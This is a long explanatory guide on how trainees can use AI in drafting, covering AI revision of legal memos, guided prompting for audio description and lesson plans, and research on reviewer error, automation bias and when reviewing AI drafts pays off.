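Schwarcz's public explanations, in the podcast and to Law360, concern tiredness and time pressure rather than grading error. The spread of grades can distinguish a real effect of AI revision from grading error. With regression to the mean, some memos move towards the middle while luck moves others to the extremes, so the spread stays about the same. If AI revision really makes memos more alike, the spread shrinks. Midwest Frontier AI describes the students as ending up "more average" with their overall ranking unchanged, which fits a real levelling effect better than it fits luck. But this is a verbal summary, and the size of the change in spread would be much better evidence.

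The earlier exam experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, in which the top students did worse with GPT-4, adds only limited support. As JDJournal (2023) describes it, the researchers compared an exam that students took without AI with a later one that they took with it, so some of the top students' decline could again be due to good luck on the first exam that didn't repeat on the second.

A better test would randomly assign students in the last stage to revise with AI, revise by hand or leave the memo alone. New graders would mark both versions of each memo without knowing which was which. Until someone does this, it seems that 20 minutes of AI revision did not help the strong memos and may well have harmed them.

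Fatigue and time pressure can't be the whole explanation either. Students had already been working for up to 145 minutes when they began revising, and the 20-minute limit left little time to compare the new version with the old one. But the students with weak memos were just as tired and had the same 20 minutes, and their memos improved. If rushing made the strong memos worse, it did so because students left changes unchecked, and an unchecked change is more likely to harm a good paragraph than a bad one.

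### An editor that changes nearly everything

Research on translation suggests a reason why those changes might be so numerous. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) asked six language models to edit professional translations of English texts into 54 languages. The models changed between 87% and 99% of the segments, which ranged from short sentences to paragraphs, while human editors working on the same drafts had changed about half (43% or 52%, depending on the selection of text).

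Human editors were slightly more likely to change passages that followed the English too literally, while the models were slightly more likely to change passages that a translator had already made idiomatic. These correlations were all weak, at +0.03 for the humans and between about −0.07 and −0.10 for the models. A model may therefore tend to replace phrases that the writer has chosen with care.

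A model that changes a lot doesn't necessarily make a draft worse. Marmonier and colleagues used an automatic error score, where lower is better, and the human drafts averaged 3.02. Most of the models' edits raised the score, in the worst case to 5.73, but the largest Gemma 4 model, from Google, lowered it slightly, to between 2.76 and 2.90. The score is based on comparison with the human editors' final version, so a good change that the editors didn't make counts against the model. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures aren't direct evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

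Still, an AI editor that rewrites nearly everything would have a levelling effect. Suppose the AI's version of a memo would score 6 out of 10, and students accept enough of its changes to move their scores halfway towards 6. A memo that started at 4 would rise to 5, and one that started at 8 would fall to 7, so the gap between them would shrink from 4 points to 2.

The same arithmetic may explain why some models lowered strong students' scores and others raised them. If the AI's own version would score 9, both memos improve. So a trainee with a good draft should ask whether the AI would have written a better one. That is hard to judge in general and depends on the task. A model may write better English than a trainee but have less information about what the partner wants.

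### Ghostwriter or source of comments

The trainee can avoid much of this by asking for comments instead of a new version. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) compared the two approaches in an experiment where experts and non-experts wrote advertisements. Some used a language model as a "ghostwriter" that produced the text, while others used it as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on their own drafts. The researchers then ran the advertisements on social media and counted the clicks.

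Comments from the model improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought their wording closer to that of the experts. Ghostwriting gave no clear benefit, and it made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that the cause was anchoring, meaning that people who started from the model's version stayed too close to it.

Clicks have the great advantage of not depending on a grader's taste. They measure whether an advertisement serves its purpose, but an advertisement can attract clicks without being accurate, so the result may not carry over to a legal memo. The models of the time were also much weaker than today's. The comparison is useful for trainees mainly because the non-experts were the ones who gained from comments. They had to produce something first, and the feedback then gave them a standard to compare it with.

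A mathematics programme at the University of Minnesota Duluth tried a similar arrangement in the summer of 2026. Every year it gives each of a small group of undergraduates an unsolved problem, and most of them write a paper for publication. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026), in *All Quiet on the AI Front*, describe how the programme added a round of AI editing before the advisors read the drafts. Hodges used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to build an editor that returns four files of comments on a student's paper. One lists typos and grammatical mistakes, one checks the mathematics, one suggests how to make particular passages clearer, and one covers content and organisation.

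The editor never rewrites anything, because the mentors wanted students to decide what to do about each comment and to keep their own style. Advisors received noticeably more polished drafts than before, and in at least one case the AI found a gap in a proof that a human reader might have taken several weeks to notice.

But some students avoided deciding which suggestions to accept. They asked an AI to flag errors, made the changes it suggested, and repeated this until it reported no more errors. Comments let students use their own judgement but don't require it, and a student who accepts every comment is in effect letting the AI rewrite the paper in stages.

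The AI's approval was also weak evidence that the paper was finished. Defant and colleagues note that language models are often better than people at following badly written arguments, so a model can approve an explanation that a human reader will not understand. Repeated revision is also risky. When Marmonier and colleagues had models revise their own translations several times, the wording moved further from the original with each version. The largest Gemma 4 model's average error score rose from 3.35 on the second version to 4.10 on the fifth, but fewer texts reached a fifth version, so the two averages don't cover the same texts.

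In the Duluth account, mentors observed ten of their students, with no comparison group. One of the mentors had joined Axiom Math, an AI company that also gave the programme money. The mentors' warning about the loop does not obviously serve the company, and it is easy to believe. They recommend that students edit a draft as well as they can before showing it to an AI, as earlier students had to do before showing a draft to a person.

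### "Draft first, then ask" and "start with AI"

One reason for trainees to write a first draft before using AI is that it helps them think independently. Schwarcz made this argument in 2023, when he told JDJournal that people tend to stop weighing an issue for themselves after somebody else has framed it. Without their own answer to compare with the AI's, trainees may not notice that the AI has answered a different question.

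The other reason to write the first draft without AI is that people learn by writing. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that lawyers build expertise by drafting, following connections through their research and learning how sure to be when the answer is unclear, and that AI interrupts all three. On this view, a trainee who starts from an AI draft loses some of that learning even if the draft is perfect. Duluth's mentors applied the same reasoning to problem-solving. They asked students to think about a difficulty for about a day before consulting AI, because being stuck often leads to an insight, but encouraged them to use it freely for finding papers and writing code.

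The case for starting with AI is that people can't apply a rule they have misunderstood. A trainee who spends an hour building a confused account of an unfamiliar area will rely on it for the rest of the project. A clear account from the AI at the start, checked against the sources, prevents this. The Minnesota results directly support this argument and go against the short-term version of what Schwarcz himself feared in 2023.

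They don't cover years of such use, and he still bans AI for his first-year students because he thinks they need to learn to question an answer before they can question an AI's. He also accepts that a different design might have produced the harm his team predicted, and other trials have found such harm. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School cites a Cornell study in which students who used AI on a first task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner.

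The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different pieces of writing. In the Minnesota experiment, the AI's early work was a set of notes. Working alone, the students then wrote the memo that answered the client's question. The experiment did not test asking AI for the finished memo, so someone who "starts with AI" that way has no reason to expect the same benefit.

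Starting with AI therefore looks most promising when the subject is new to the trainee, the sources are few enough to read in full, and a later step will make the trainee use the material without help. All three were true in Minnesota. The researchers advise lawyers to use AI where they can assess its reasoning. Their best result came on a subject chosen to be unfamiliar, but the students could still assess Gemini's synthesis because they had all 12 pages in front of them. A trainee who asks for a summary of a whole area of law has no such packet, and would need to know the area already to see what was missing.

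Drafting before using AI makes more sense when writing is the skill the trainee has to learn, or when the trainee knows things about the client, class or audience that the AI doesn't. It also gives a supervisor a version that is entirely the trainee's own. But drafting takes time, and a weak first draft may take longer to repair than an AI draft would take to check.

For the last stage, the evidence supports treating strong and weak drafts differently. An AI rewrite will probably improve a weak draft and is unlikely to do it much harm, though the trainee may not learn why the new version is better. With a strong draft, it is safer to ask for a list of possible errors and make the changes by hand. Trainees don't always know which kind they have written, but they can ask a colleague or supervisor if there is time. If only 20 minutes are left, a list of comments is still the better request,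 because they can ignore a bad comment, whereas a bad change in a rewritten memo stays there until somebody finds it.

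## Instructing the AI: guided and unguided drafts

Whether AI is used early or late, a poor instruction can leave almost as much work as writing from scratch. The best evidence is the audio description experiment by Do and colleagues. Thirty novices wrote descriptions from scratch, edited unguided GPT-4o drafts made with the prompt "describe the scene", and edited guided GPT-4o drafts.

### Two ways to draft a description

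Narration has to fit around a video's soundtrack. A describer can put a sentence into a gap in the dialogue or pause the video while the narrator speaks. The experienced describers who advised the team wanted as few pauses as possible.

The guided drafts came from a process with four steps:

1. Software splits the video into scenes. It samples about two frames a second and starts a new scene when one frame differs enough from the last. A second program transcribes the speech and records when each word is spoken.
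2. For each scene, GPT-4o receives professional guidelines, the transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes. The guidelines tell it, for example, to copy on-screen text exactly, use characters' names and avoid giving away surprises. It returns a list of events with start times.
3. If a description is too long for its gap, GPT-4o shortens it. The software then times the new version with a synthetic voice and, if it still runs over, sends it back with the number of seconds to cut. If no version fits, another prompt decides whether the information is worth a pause.
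4. Synthetic voices record the result, with one voice for what happens and another for on-screen text.

Across the five videos, each about two minutes long, the unguided drafts contained 185 separate descriptions, 113 of which paused the video. The guided drafts contained 95, of which 15 paused it. For a neuroscience lesson, the unguided draft had 63 descriptions and the guided one had 12, although their word counts were almost the same.

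Besides written guidelines, the guided process included information the model would otherwise have lacked, measurements of its output and requests for corrections. The experiment tests all of these together, so we can't tell how much the guidelines contributed.

### Time and effort

Before the session, the novices received description guidelines and two half-hour recordings of a professional at work. Each then described one video from scratch and edited two unguided and two guided drafts. The drafts were labelled only "A" and "B". Two cooking videos and a clip from the animated film *Tangled* counted as easy, and the neuroscience lesson and an origami tutorial as hard.

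| | From scratch | Unguided draft | Guided draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, easy videos | 38 minutes | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Mean time, hard videos | Not tested | 32 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Workload out of 100, easy videos | 42 | 37 | 29 |
| Workload out of 100, hard videos | Not tested | 45 | 33 |
| Deletions per session | – | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text changes per session | – | 5.6 | 2.4 |
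| Insertions per session | – | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The difference in time between guided and unguided drafts is large and well supported. It is less certain that an unguided draft saves time over writing from scratch. Do and colleagues report that saving as significant at p = 0.032, but the figure matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. The novices' ratings of their own workload after each video also showed no clear benefit from an unguided draft over writing from scratch.

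Nobody described a hard video from scratch, because the researchers thought the sessions would become too long. This gap matters because drafts might help most, or do most harm, on hard material. Several novices said they would have struggled to describe the neuroscience diagrams alone. But the professional describer who reviewed sample drafts thought the unguided neuroscience draft would probably need deleting completely.

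### What the novices changed

Most of the extra work on the unguided drafts was removing repetition. Of 664 deletions, 83% removed something another description already covered, 9% removed something the soundtrack made clear, 5% removed descriptions that were not useful, and 3% removed false ones. One video, the neuroscience lesson, accounted for 423 of the deletions and raised the average to 11.3 a session. The other four videos averaged between five and six.

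A novice can spot repetition without knowing much about audio description, so these deletions took time but probably little skill. The guidance mostly saved the novices from tidying up. The model had the transcript and the earlier descriptions, so it could avoid repeating them.

Changes to wording were more substantial. Nearly half of the text changes to unguided drafts, and a third of those to guided ones, altered most of the information in a description. Novices also rewrote cooking steps as direct instructions, changing "Oil is added to the mixture" to "Add 1/2 tbs oil to the mixture". That made the description more useful to someone cooking along and restored a quantity that the unguided draft had left out.

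The two kinds of draft needed opposite timing corrections. With unguided drafts, novices mostly removed pauses that the video didn't need. With guided drafts, they more often added a pause, usually because a description overlapped with speech or with another description. The guided process was set up to avoid pauses and sometimes left out ones that were needed. But there were only 21 pause changes to the guided drafts in total, compared with 122 to the unguided ones.

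### Errors that stayed in

Guidance did not remove the need to check facts. The guided origami draft gave the turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The guided neuroscience draft described a circle as being around the centre of the neuron when it was around the centre of the section with the branches. Two of 15 editors changed that sentence, and one of them only deleted the word "center".

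These novices were still paying some attention, since in the same origami video they corrected a draft that called a horizontal fold diagonal. An angle is harder to judge by eye, and 45 degrees sounds as plausible as 90. But a blind listener who follows an instruction with the wrong angle will end up with the wrong fold.

Missing information was also harder to notice when people started from a draft. Both drafts of a fritter recipe left out the baking powder, although the video displayed the quantity prominently. Of the people who wrote from scratch, 14 of 16 included it, compared with 5 of the 8 who edited the guided draft and 1 of the 6 who edited the unguided draft. The groups are small and this is a single ingredient, but the order makes sense. People writing from scratch have to work out what the video shows, while editors can just check the sentences already there, and those with the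 unguided draft also had far more to fix.

The clearest case of anchoring came from an unguided draft that called Rapunzel "the woman" throughout. One novice noticed that the draft had missed her hiding and improved the content by adding a sentence about it, but kept the weak wording "the woman". This is only one example, and Do and colleagues did not measure how often such anchoring occurred.

Research on another kind of writing suggests that a draft's initial strengths and weaknesses can remain after heavy editing. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared abstracts written by people and by AI. The AI abstracts started with better structure but weaker overall coherence, and these differences remained after editors made about 300 edits per abstract.

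Extra context can also cause problems when editors can't see it. The guided process had access to the fritter video's YouTube description, which mentioned chili sauce, but the editors could not see the description. One of them changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup" because the video showed only something red. A trainee who gives an AI background documents should keep them open while editing to check details that the AI took from them.

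### Who judged the quality?

The experiment shows that guidance saved work, but not that it improved the final descriptions, because nobody rated them. The professional describer reviewed only sample drafts, before the novices edited them, and found most of the guided ones at least useful and easy to correct in place. Some novices may have finished editing the guided drafts quickly because the drafts already looked complete.

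*VideoA11y* (Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence by better isolating the effect of written guidance. It compares descriptions by GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that can interpret images, when prompted with and without 42 guidelines taken from professional sources. In ratings by 150 sighted people, the guidelines improved all four qualities measured: detail, objectivity, accuracy and clarity. Without the guidelines, the model's descriptions were more detailed than those of untrained human writers but otherwise about as good.

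Forty blind and low-vision people then compared the guided AI descriptions with those of untrained writers, and chose the AI version 180 times out of 200. This comparison favoured the AI, which had been given the human version to improve. The human versions also came from existing video collections in which the average description was only 20 words long, against 52 for the AI. In a harder test, seven professional describers compared the AI versions with descriptions that accessibility researchers had written using the same guidelines. They preferred the AI version for 33 of 47 videos, but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly.

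Li and colleagues used unedited AI descriptions in all these comparisons. We still don't know whether a novice's 14 minutes of editing makes a guided draft better for listeners.

### Lesson plans and longer prompts

It would be easy to conclude that a more detailed prompt always gives a better draft. The evidence from lesson plans is less encouraging.

*Civic Education in the Age of AI* examined AI lesson plans for the eighth-grade civics standards in Massachusetts. According to Education Week (2025), asking for a "highly interactive" lesson instead of using a general prompt made little difference to quality. This is not very surprising, because the phrase doesn't specify what pupils should do. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers recommend a much more detailed prompt that specifies the age group, the state and at least three activities in which pupils evaluate or create something.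 This advice is sensible, but the comparison that Education Week describes did not test it.

A detailed request can also fail. In *Lesson planning with ChatGPT for inquiry-based biology instruction*, Großmann, Koberstein-Schwarz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 60 plans for lessons on how scientists investigate, such as by observing or experimenting, and scored them on ten criteria. Twenty-two plans got less than half the marks, and only five got 75% or more. The biology was usually accurate, but many plans shifted to teaching biological facts, which the prompts had not asked for. The plans were therefore stronger on correctness than on fitness for purpose, and a trainee who checked only the facts would have approved many of the bad ones.

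Chance also affects the result, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. When GPT-4 gets the same request for a language lesson in ten new chats, the plans can differ by five or more items on a 25-item checklist. That is more than the average difference between plans from a basic prompt and plans from a very detailed one. Pasting the checklist into the prompt helps a little, but supplying a blank lesson template can make the plans shorter and more formulaic. Even then, the model may leave out something the prompt asks for. Only about half the plans included a connection to the culture of the language, which the checklist explicitly required.

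A trainee who tries two prompts once each and keeps the one that gave the better plan may therefore have learned nothing about the prompts. Some research has the same problem. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) compared three popular prompt formats on five models, keeping the amount of detail the same. One format, which gives the model a role, an action, a context and instructions for presentation, seemed to produce the fewest factual errors. But each model wrote only one plan per format and software did the scoring, so the difference could easily be luck.

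*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests why extra detail has such mixed effects. The researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and tested what models did when a prompt left some out. The models often met the unstated requirements anyway, so stating them would have gained little. But they did so inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to make them miss an unstated requirement than a stated one. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long, complicated instructions.

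The audio description process avoided some of these difficulties by dividing the work into small steps and timing the descriptions. Software can check whether a description fits into 4.2 seconds and send it back if it doesn't, but judging whether a lesson plan is inquiry-based takes a person who knows what such a lesson looks like. This probably explains part of the difference between the two fields, though the experiments also measured different outcomes. Do and colleagues measured editing work, while the lesson-plan researchers scored the plans themselves.

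### Correcting the objectives first

A person can also step in between the stages. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Shiksha Copilot*, studied the lesson-planning system of that name with 1,043 teachers. The system is for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. Before teachers saw any plans, 23 curators, a mix of experienced teachers and student educators, reviewed the AI's work in stages. GPT-4o first proposed learning objectives for a chapter, and the curators corrected them. GPT-4o then wrote the plan using the corrected objectives and passages from the state textbook.

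The proposed objectives needed extensive editing. For a lesson on the reflection of light, they covered basic definitions but left out how images form and the types of mirror. If the model had written the plan from that list, the curators would have had to add whole activities and explanations later, which takes much longer than adding two lines to the objectives.

After that, the English plans needed little work. Curators changed 314 of 7,744 blocks of content, or 4.1%, and about 70% of those changes were only to formatting. Roughly 90 blocks had changes to substance, many involving wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions. One curator said that correcting the objectives definitely required an expert teacher, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the few problems left in the plan. For a trainee, this means the hardest judgement comes before there is a draft, so a supervisor with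 only ten minutes might do better to review the objectives than the finished plan.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 4.1%. Dennison and colleagues did not generate plans from uncorrected objectives for comparison, so the textbook passages or the model itself may partly explain the low figure. The figure also depends on who was checking, since a low editing rate can reflect a lenient curator as well as a good draft. Individual curators changed anywhere from none of the blocks to almost 17%, and differences between curators were much larger than differences between subjects.

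Correcting an early stage also can't prevent errors that enter later. The objectives were fine by the time another model translated the plans into Kannada, the state's main language, but curators still had to edit 94.4% of the blocks in the 26 plans analysed. The translations were often too literal, and in one case "mirrors" became "glasses".

### Prompts for a better model

A prompt that works well with one model may not make full use of the next. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They showed each of 1,893 people a picture and gave them 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible by writing at least ten prompts. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

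People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about 0.19 SD. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. The words were the same, so the resulting gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total, must come from the model. The remaining gain of 0.0079 came from how people adapted their prompts to DALL-E 3. The evidence for that part is weaker (p = 0.024), so this roughly even split is only an estimate.

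On DALL-E 2, the older model, the longer prompts did not produce measurably better results than the original prompts. Detail is useful only if the model can act on it, which is a good reason to retest old prompts when the model changes.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. MIT Sloan's *Study* wrongly describes this as a 58% fall in performance, but the group still did better than the people using DALL-E 2. Asking a chatbot to improve a prompt can be useful, but the user should read the new version before running it.

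These people learned by trial and error in under half an hour, without a course in prompting. But they had the target picture in front of them and could see how close each attempt came. Jahani told MIT Sloan that the findings apply to tasks with clear, measurable outcomes. A trainee writing a memo has no finished version to compare with, and the nearest substitute is a good example from the same office.

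### A weak prompt and a stronger one

The café owner's leaking roof from the beginning can show what useful detail looks like. The trainee attaches the lease and a note of the facts. His weak prompt is: "Write a memo on whether our client can repair the roof and deduct the cost from her rent." He could add these lines:

| Added line | Quality attribute it protects |
|---|---|
| "Write one page for a partner who has to advise the client today. Put the recommendation first." | Fitness for purpose, organisation |
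| "Mention the general law of landlord and tenant only where it changes the answer." | Fitness for purpose |
| "Quote the lease, with the clause number, for every condition and deadline." | Accuracy |
| "List every condition for deducting the cost. Beside each, give the fact that meets it, or write 'not met' or 'not known'." | Completeness, accuracy |
| "Keep the lease's exact words for notice and time limits." | Precision |

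Nobody has tested this prompt, and it does not guarantee that the chatbot will follow each line correctly. Some of the lines mainly make mistakes easier to find. The chatbot may still write "fourteen days", but if it has to quote the clause, the trainee can compare the two in seconds. If it has to put a fact beside "written notice", the telephone call will appear next to a condition it plainly doesn't meet.

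The line about general law shows how protecting one attribute can damage another. "Leave out the general law" would shorten the memo, but it might also remove a statute that overrides the lease. The prompt has no line about clear, professional English because a chatbot will usually write that way anyway, and every extra instruction makes the others easier to miss.

The trainee would do better still to ask for the list of conditions first, correct it against the lease, and only then ask for the memo, as the curators in Karnataka corrected the objectives before the plan. He can also ask for the list twice, in separate chats. If one list counts the telephone call as notice and the other doesn't, he knows which clause to read again. If they agree, he still has to read the clause, because both could be wrong.

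## Checking the draft: what reviewers catch and when review pays

Good instructions reduce the faults in an AI draft but don't eliminate them, so somebody still has to check it. Reviewers miss many faults, even when they know the AI can be wrong. To measure how many they miss, researchers need to know in advance which outputs are faulty, and the surest way to know is to plant the faults themselves.

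### What reviewers catch

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the vocabulary suits the intended learner. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberate errors, each at least two points from the AI's real score.

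The reviewers flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, where a flag means an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They flagged 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which are the largest the scale allows (a 5 in place of a 1, or the reverse).

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on how much doubt counts as a flag, and both would have been higher if a rating of 3 out of 5 had counted. A measure without a cut-off makes the reviewers look slightly better. Given one planted score and one sound score, they agreed less with the planted one about 77% of the time.

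The 44% catch rate is specific to this study. There were only 26 planted errors, and Dong and colleagues kept only those that a viewer could verify from the video, which makes them easier to catch than many errors in a legal memo. On the other hand, the reviewers had to check ten scores for every video and faced no consequences for missing an error.

Reviewers seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was sound. This may not have been a failure to act, since a reviewer who had already scored a video correctly had nothing to change after rejecting a wrong score from the AI. A trainee with an AI draft is in a different position, because an error stays in the memo until someone removes it.

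Whether reviewers catch an error depends on their knowledge of the subject as well as the size of the error. One of the videos, about the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone, and one remarked that they did not know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. People who don't know the answer can't tell a wrong detail of this kind from a right one, as with the 45-degree fold in the origami draft.

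Unlike most errors, an invented source may go unnoticed even in very careful reading, because a made-up case can have a believable name, court and year. A quick search will usually expose it. None of these experiments planted an invented source, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch one, but the rate probably depends much more on whether reviewers look the case up than on how closely they read the memo.

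Omissions are even harder to catch. A missing recommendation in a memo is easy to spot because readers expect one, but if the memo leaves out one exception to a rule, the surrounding sentences can still read well. Several of the novices who edited drafts for the fritter video left out the baking powder, even though they could see it on screen.

### Following wrong advice

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment on this in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

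Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar experiment with 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). Each resident read 15 written cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Each case included a percentage labelled as the AI's estimate of the cancer risk, and the researchers randomly varied which residents saw a correct estimate and which saw a wrong one. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

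| Who made the decision | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but much more among the residents. Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, while the advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed. This may be because the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, but the residents read descriptions of what the scans showed and could easily reject a low risk estimate next to a textbook description of a cancer. The groups of residents were also small, and all the advanced ones had done the rotation, so we can't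 tell whether years of practice or knowledge of breast imaging protected them.

The early-stage residents were especially vulnerable on the cancer cases, where their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrongly reassuring. They were also more confident in the wrong estimates than the advanced residents were, with a median rating of 3 out of 5 compared with 1.

The gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Neither experiment had people decide the same cases without suggestions, so each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

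People can also make mistakes because the AI doesn't warn them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a professional fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors with ten British breast-screening readers. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. A trainee who asks a chatbot to list the problems in a contract similarly risks missing any that the chatbot leaves out.

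People who agree with a wrong AI may not have followed it, because they make many of the same mistakes alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 qualified family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background, unseen by the doctors, and they still matched its wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time. Automation bias, the tendency to follow the AI's suggestions even when they are wrong, therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

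The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison favours the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, include a comparison group without AI, which the radiology experiments lack, but they test people on puzzles instead of professional work. They gave 359 people seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer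 to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

People without AI got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

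Like the raw figure for the family doctors, the 79.8% exaggerates the surrender, because the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach alone and some who "followed" it would have given it anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better, but it understates the effect on people who asked the AI, since participants consulted it on only about half the problems.

Payment and feedback reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for right answers and told that same half after each problem whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback at work is also much slower, and a wrong notice period may go unnoticed until the landlord's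 lawyer replies.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't fully protect against them either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received chatbot suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. A trainee might therefore accept a senior colleague's mistake as readily as a chatbot's.

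People defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for supervisors because reviewers often give the least scrutiny to the outputs that need it most.

### When review pays

Review takes time, and reviewers sometimes spoil work that was sound. It is worth doing when the expected saving is larger than the expected cost:

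p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

- p is the share of drafts that are faulty.
- h is the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes a fault.
- L is the loss from a fault that nobody fixes.
- f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound draft.
- M is the loss from a spoiled draft.
- c is the cost of one review.

For example, the EduPanel rates give an h of 0.44 and an f of 0.10. Suppose that a missed fault adds ten hours of work later, a spoiled draft adds one hour, and a review takes half an hour. If 20 out of 100 drafts are faulty, the reviewer fixes about nine of them, which saves 88 hours. The reviewer also spoils eight of the 80 sound drafts, which adds eight hours, and spends 50 hours on the reviews. The net saving is 30 hours. If only five drafts are faulty, the reviewer saves 22 hours, but the reviews and spoiled drafts take up nearly 60.

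The break-even point is where the two sides are equal, at p = (f·M + c) / (h·L + f·M). With these figures it is about 13%. It moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Review pays if the share of faulty drafts is above |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 13% |
| A missed fault costs 100 hours | 1.4% |
| The reviewer fixes only half the faults caught | 26% |
| A spoiled draft costs ten hours | 28% |
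| A review takes six minutes and catches just as much | 4.4% |

These figures are illustrative, since the hours are invented and the rates come from people checking scores for teaching videos. The example also assumes that reviewers change everything they flag, so every caught fault gets fixed and every false alarm spoils a sound draft. A sensible reviewer looks up a flagged point before changing it, which makes the review slower but spoils fewer sound drafts.

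The share of faulty drafts, p, is the hardest number to know. A supervisor can estimate it by thoroughly checking a sample of old drafts, but a small sample can easily miss rare faults. Even if 20 drafts in a row are sound, the true share of faulty ones could be as high as about 14%. That is too little evidence to stop reviewing when a missed fault wastes ten hours, let alone 100.

The rule is often more useful for one part of a draft than for the whole. Comparing the notice period in the café memo with the lease takes about three minutes and will almost always reveal a mistake if there is one. If the check catches 95% of wrong periods, spoils 1% of right ones and prevents a ten-hour loss, it is worth doing even when fewer than one memo in 100 has the period wrong. Rereading the whole memo for anything odd takes longer and catches less, so it makes sense to start with the details that are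 quick to verify and would cause large losses if wrong.

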